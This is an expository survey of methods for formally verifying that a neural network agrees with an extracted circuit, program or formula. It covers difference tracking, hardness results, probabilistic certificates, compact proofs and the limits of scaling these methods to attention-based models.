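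A neural-network verifier is a program that searches a stated region for an input on which the network's output breaks a given rule. It finds one, proves that there is none, or runs out of time. To compare N with P, the auditor joins them into one larger network that feeds the same input to both and outputs both results. The verifier then searches the region for an input that makes these results differ by more than the tolerance ε. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this joined network a siamese encoding and use it to compare networks with circuits extracted from them.

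A circuit is already a network, but the auditor may have to rewrite other kinds of surrogate as networks. For example, ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) gives the parity of two bits a and b.

The verifier starts from the limits on each input and calculates limits for every unit, layer by layer. If the limits on the total entering a ReLU unit are both positive or both negative, the unit is linear throughout the region. Otherwise the verifier can split the region into two cases, one for each sign, and calculate tighter limits for each. If n units have totals of undecided sign, this can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, although a single calculation often settles many of them.

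Feeding both networks the same input doesn't help much if the verifier then limits their outputs separately. Suppose N multiplies a number between 0 and 10 by 2, and P multiplies it by 1.99. N's output is between 0 and 20 and P's is between 0 and 19.9, so these limits alone allow a difference of up to 20. The real difference is never more than 0.1. To get the better answer, the verifier has to carry the difference itself from layer to layer. If W and W′ are the two networks' weights in a layer, x is N's input to that layer and δ is the difference so far, the difference before the next ReLU is

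(W − W′)·x + W′·δ,

plus any difference between the constant terms. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates this with two identical copies of a network. Tracking the difference gives exactly 0 at every layer, which proves that they are equivalent, while separate analysis leaves a range of possible differences.

In the 20-bit example, suppose N computes the same five-bit parity as P and then flips the answer if the first ten bits are all 1. The auditor wants to prove that N and P agree whenever the first bit is 0. A verifier that bounds their outputs separately can't prove this until it has fixed all five parity bits, which takes up to 32 cases. For a parity of 100 bits, it could take 2¹⁰⁰. If the verifier instead bounds the difference between the outputs, the parities cancel, and N never flips its answer because the first bit is 0, so one case is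 enough for inputs of any length. Without the condition on the first bit, the verifier would return a string that starts with ten 1s as a counterexample.

### Why agreement is harder to prove than disagreement

Czumaj and Sohler proved that exact verification is hard even for the surrogate "return 0". In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) studies rules of the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one", where the conditions combine linear inequalities. Deciding whether such a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so every false rule has a short proof that it is false, and a fast algorithm for checking rules would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

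The hardness proof works much like Czumaj and Sohler's. It turns a logical puzzle into a network that outputs 0 on every allowed input exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

One input that breaks a rule is enough to prove that the rule fails. Wurm's version of this proof for real-valued inputs lists which units are active and which inequalities hold, which leaves a system of linear inequalities that a computer can solve efficiently. Most complexity theorists believe that some rules that hold have no short proof.

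Wurm also shows that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether a list of rules contradicts itself, or whether it leaves the output undetermined on some input. For a network with real inputs and numerical outputs, no finite list of such rules can fully determine the function unless the function is constant. A rule can restrict the input and the output, but it can't express a relation between them such as "the output is twice the input". There is therefore a small box of inputs where the same rules apply throughout, and the network's outputs inside it can be rearranged without breaking any rule. A surrogate that gives the output as a formula doesn't have this limitation.

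These results concern the hardest networks. Experiments show how long verification takes on networks that people have trained for ordinary tasks.

### Circuits that match throughout a region

Hadad and colleagues extracted circuits from four image networks. Their procedure starts with the whole network, switches off one component at a time, and leaves it off if the remaining circuit still matches the network. In the sampling-based version, the circuit only has to match on a batch of three images. In the other version, a verifier has to prove a match on every image in a small region around each of the three. They then used the verifier to check whether the sampling-based circuits also matched throughout those regions.

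The components are neurons for MNIST and filters for the other networks. Filters detect small patterns across an image. The sizes and times are averages.

| Dataset | Components in network | Sampling: time | Sampling: components kept | Sampling: matched throughout region | Proof: time | Proof: components kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 31 | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
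| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

All the proved circuits matched throughout their regions, and they were only slightly larger than the others. But three images are a very small sample, so the experiment doesn't show how well a circuit would do if it had to match on thousands of random images from the region. The percentages also exclude the 1% to 5% of batches on which the final check of the sampling-based circuit timed out.

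For MNIST, the proof guarantees that the circuit's score for the correct digit differs from the network's by at most 2 when each pixel changes by at most 0.01. It doesn't limit the scores for the other nine digits, so the guarantee could hold even if the circuit chose a different digit from the network.

A larger region makes the circuit less useful as an explanation. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each MNIST pixel to change by 0.05, none of the sampling-based circuits matched the network throughout the region. The proved circuits did, but they kept an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons and took 1,700 seconds to find. Somani's bracket circuit similarly got every prompt in its last held-out gate right only after it had grown to include all the attention heads.

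The verifier can also check a circuit under a range of replacement values for the components outside it. In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues proved that circuits matched the network on the batch images, whichever single image in the region supplied those values. Circuits found by replacing the outside components with zeros or averages passed this test only 33% to 63% of the time. The proofs took from 176 seconds for TaxiNet to 5,409 seconds for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the proved circuits averaged 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for circuits found using zeros and 19.2 for those found using averages.

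A proof for one circuit does not automatically apply to a larger circuit that contains it. In one example, a network computes x + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The last two terms cancel, so a circuit that keeps only x matches the network, but adding just one of the other terms breaks the match. Under suitable conditions, a proof that covers changes to both the input and the missing components rules out such mismatches in larger circuits.

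### Allowing a small share of exceptions

A worst-case proof fails if the outputs differ by more than the tolerance on even one input. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) proves a weaker claim about compressed networks, that the original and compressed outputs differ by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of an input region. The method tracks the difference through the layers, encloses it between two linear functions of the input, and calculates, without sampling, how often those functions can go outside the tolerance.

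For the last step they use Bernstein's inequality. If a quantity Z has mean μ and variance σ² and never differs from its mean by more than M, then

Pr[Z − μ ≥ t] ≤ exp(−t²/(2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

An earlier tool, PROVEN, used Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance. The variance should be small when two networks are nearly the same, so an inequality that uses it should give a tighter bound.

In their illustration, x is uniform between −1 and 1, the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that at least 13.9% of inputs are within the tolerance, and Bernstein's guarantees 23.6%. A direct calculation guarantees 77.8%, because the upper bound never exceeds 0.43 and the lower bound falls below −0.5 only when x is below −5/9. Direct calculation is harder with many input variables, but the example shows that even the better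 inequality can guarantee far less agreement than the bounds imply.

The largest network they tested classifies CIFAR-10 images and has five layers of 2,048 neurons. They pruned it and let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary. With 1% pruning and a tolerance of 0.015, a worst-case proof covered changes of up to 0.460 in each of those pixels. The new method, which allowed exceptions on at most 0.01% of the region, covered changes of up to 0.500. With 15% pruning and a tolerance of 0.12, the limits were 0.368 for the worst-case proof and 0.439 for the new method. Allowing rare exceptions extended the range by only 9% to 20%.

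An auditor could also support the 99.99% claim with 95% confidence by testing 29,956 random inputs from the region and finding no exceptions. The proof removes the remaining 5% risk, but Li and colleagues have to assume that the inputs vary independently.

Their method works well because a compressed network has nearly the same weights as the original. Where pruning has removed a neuron, they insert one that always outputs 0 so that the two networks have the same layout. The method would also suit many circuits, but a Python program usually has no layers or weights to match with the network's.

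### Somani's refuted program and verified circuit

Somani used a solver to check readable programs for two of the sparse circuits found by Gao and colleagues. For each circuit, Somani fitted a small ReLU network to its behaviour, wrote a program in a restricted language, and had the solver search for any input on which the program and the small network gave different answers.

The program for closing quotation marks matched all the examples used to select it, but the solver found a counterexample, the input `!"!`. The program output a double quotation mark, while the circuit and the small network both output a single one. The program's answer appears correct, but a faithful surrogate has to reproduce the network's mistakes too. For the bracket-counting task, the solver proved that the program and the small network agreed on every input in the bounded domain. That proof extends to the original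 circuit only where the small network matches it.

The GPT-2-sized model was much harder to encode. Attention multiplies variables together, which gives a solver nonlinear formulas. Building the full formula for one prompt took about 494 seconds, so building it for all 1,280 prompts would have taken more than seven days.

Somani made verification practical by giving the model simpler attention and activation functions and removing all 25 normalisation layers. Somani then replaced two attention heads with programs and recalibrated only the weights that read and write information for those heads. The final circuit needed only one of these replacements. On a given prompt, a program always attends to the same positions, and the sign of each activation can be determined in advance, so the circuit reduces to arithmetic with exact fractions. The verifier checked all 1,280 prompts in 66.61 seconds.

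The result applies to this modified model, not the original. Before Somani installed the programs, the model still made 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correctly with the two heads they would replace switched off. The model therefore had another way to choose the quotation mark that the three-edge circuit doesn't explain.

Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on every prompt is enough to check its choices on a fixed list. The verifier is more useful for a robustness property that covers infinitely many cases. Suppose every number in the model's final internal vector can change by up to ε. The gap between the scores of two tokens can then shrink by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their output weights. If the gap is larger than that, the choice stays the same. For the least robust of the 1,280 prompts, ε could be as large as 0.01515 without changing the choice.

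### Extracting a formula along with its proof

The procedure in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* proves that a formula matches a network while extracting the formula. The researchers trained small networks to recognise relations, such as whether a person has a father or whether a path of at most six steps connects two points in a graph. The extractor divides the possible inputs into logical cases and, for each case, calculates intervals that contain the network's internal values. It rounds the ends of the intervals outwards after every calculation so that rounding errors can't leave a true value outside. The network's answer is yes if its final value is at least 0, so the extractor can determine the answer for a case if the interval for that value lies entirely on one side of 0.

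In one network, the final value is between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for a person with no father and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for a person with one. The extracted formula is therefore "there is a y who is the father of x", and it matches the network on families of any size.

A finite proof can cover any number of people or points because the network caps its counts at 8. Each counted object adds about 0.482 to a count, so 17 objects always reach the cap. The extractor can check each number of objects from 0 to 16 and treat 17 or more as a single case.

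In 96 of 140 training runs, the extracted formula matched both its network and the intended rule. In another 26, the extractor found a formula, but the checker didn't support the logic needed to compare it with the intended rule. The formula therefore provably matched its network in at least 122 runs. This count is more relevant to an auditor than the 96, which also depends on whether the network learned the task.

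Some of the formulas exposed errors that testing had missed. Two networks with no errors on the validation or test data gave the right answer only if the graph contained at least one point that wasn't red. The researchers noticed this condition in the formulas and built all-red graphs on which the networks failed. In a separate experiment, a checker that ran networks on eight fixed graphs accepted ten networks as correctly reversing the direction of connections, but two of them were wrong.

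The method relies on an architecture that suits extraction, in which the learned part of each network has at most 12 hidden units and the states passed between steps can only be −1 or 1. Each extraction was limited to 30 minutes and 6 GB of memory, and 34 of 294 checks reached a resource limit. The formulas can also be unreadable at first. One rule, for whether a point is next to a red point, was 355,428 characters long before simplification reduced it to a short statement.

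### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove something about it. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A program that returns the largest number is always right on this task, so each network's accuracy is the rate at which it agrees with that program.

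The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. Because attention produces a weighted average, the researchers could prove that a network is right on a list if it is right on the simpler lists that have the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other value from the original. This greatly reduces the number of combinations to check. Shorter proofs reduce it further by grouping together all numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst case for each group.

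| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average agreement proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million lists | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check simpler lists | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also group small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first, but it shows only that disagreement is at most 4.69%, while the first shows that it is at most 0.08%. Testing 63 random lists and finding no disagreement would establish the same 4.69% limit with 95% confidence.

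The proved agreement falls because a proof has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. In these networks, the matrix that controls attention has one pattern about 600 times stronger than the next, so replacing the whole matrix with that pattern causes little error. But the matrix is a product of several others, and multiplying them out takes time. A shorter proof would simplify each factor separately, which leaves a small error in every one. Because it isn't known how these errors interact, the proof has to allow for the most harmful combination. The resulting bound on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, too large to guarantee any agreement.

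The Lipschitz bounds for stacked blocks became useless for a similar reason, but here the problem arises inside a single attention head. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up in practice. They suggest that future work might have to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later applied the approach to networks that combine two permutations of five objects. Its verifier takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and uses the explanation to build an idealised network. It calculates the right answer's lead over the others in the idealised network, then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. It counts the real network as correct on an input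 only if this bound guarantees that the right answer still scores highest.

For 45% of the networks, the verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95%, and it ran three times faster than testing every input. The time saved is modest because there are only 14,400 pairs of permutations to test. The verifier is more useful for comparing explanations. Two earlier research teams had explained the same kind of network in different ways, and neither explanation was enough on its own to prove a useful bound.

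### When a costly proof is cheap to check

Wu and colleagues designed their verifier so that a wrong explanation can make the proved accuracy too low, but never too high. People might spend months finding an explanation, but anyone who receives it only has to run the verifier and doesn't need to trust them or repeat their work.

A disagreement is always easy to confirm by running N and P on the input where they differ. Agreement can be much harder to check, even with the complete proof in hand. A verifier that splits a region into cases can record the splits and why no disagreement is possible in each final case. Someone checking this record can skip the failed proof attempts but still has to go through every final case, so a record with 2⁴⁰ final cases is of little practical use.

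The circuits of Hadad and colleagues also take less work to check than to find, but the difference is smaller. To find a circuit, they decided whether to keep each component in turn, which took about 20 seconds per component for MNIST and 41 for CIFAR-10. A recipient only has to verify the final circuit again, but must still run or trust a complicated solver.

A proof is easy to check when a few cases cover the whole domain. A few cases can be enough if most of the difference between N and P cancels, or if an explanation shows that many inputs behave the same way. Developers can also design or modify the network to make this possible. Somani's final check took about a minute, but only after 5,000 steps of extra training to remove the normalisation layers, a search for suitable programs, and recalibration. This preparation makes most sense if the developers were going to use the modified model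 anyway, or if many people need to check it.

For a tolerance ε such as 1%, comparing N and P on random inputs will usually take much less work than a proof. A proof becomes more attractive as ε shrinks, because the number of random samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. A proof that N and P agree on every input in a domain also remains valid when the distribution of inputs changes within that domain, and it rules out hidden triggers there.

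### The largest systems so far

Each of these methods has worked only on small networks or on narrow claims about larger ones.

| Source | Largest system | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | CIFAR-10 network with 72 filters | Score for the correct class, in small regions around three images |
| Li and colleagues | Five layers of 2,048 neurons | At least 99.99% of a region in which 30 pixels vary |
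| Somani | Three-edge circuit in a modified GPT-2-sized model | Choice between two tokens on 1,280 prompts |
| *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* | Networks with up to 12 hidden units in the learned part | Every yes-or-no output, for graphs and families of any size |
| Gross and colleagues | Transformer with one layer and one attention head | Average accuracy on 16.8 million lists |
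| Wu and colleagues | Network with one hidden layer | Average accuracy on 14,400 pairs |

Attention is a major obstacle to extending these proofs. Zhang and colleagues note that complete verifiers, which always reach the right answer given enough time, scale poorly to attention layers. Their method for certifying attention patterns handled up to four layers on an artificial task, and they tested it for pruning only on a model with 1,218 parameters.

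Rounding is another difficulty, because several of these proofs assume exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on the code that runs neural networks. The verifiers did best on individual components, such as single layers and activation functions, but solved less than 10% of the problems that involved whole networks.

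Researchers have developed proof methods for much larger models, but these compare implementations of the same model. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks whether implementations in different software frameworks are equivalent. It also describes TrainVerify, which checks that splitting a large language model's training across many machines does not change the computation. TrainVerify works one stage at a time and shrinks the arrays of numbers involved, which helps it scale to frontier models. A verifier can match two implementations piece by piece because they share most of their structure. A short program extracted from a network omits most of the network's structure, so the proof has to show that nothing omitted affects the answer.
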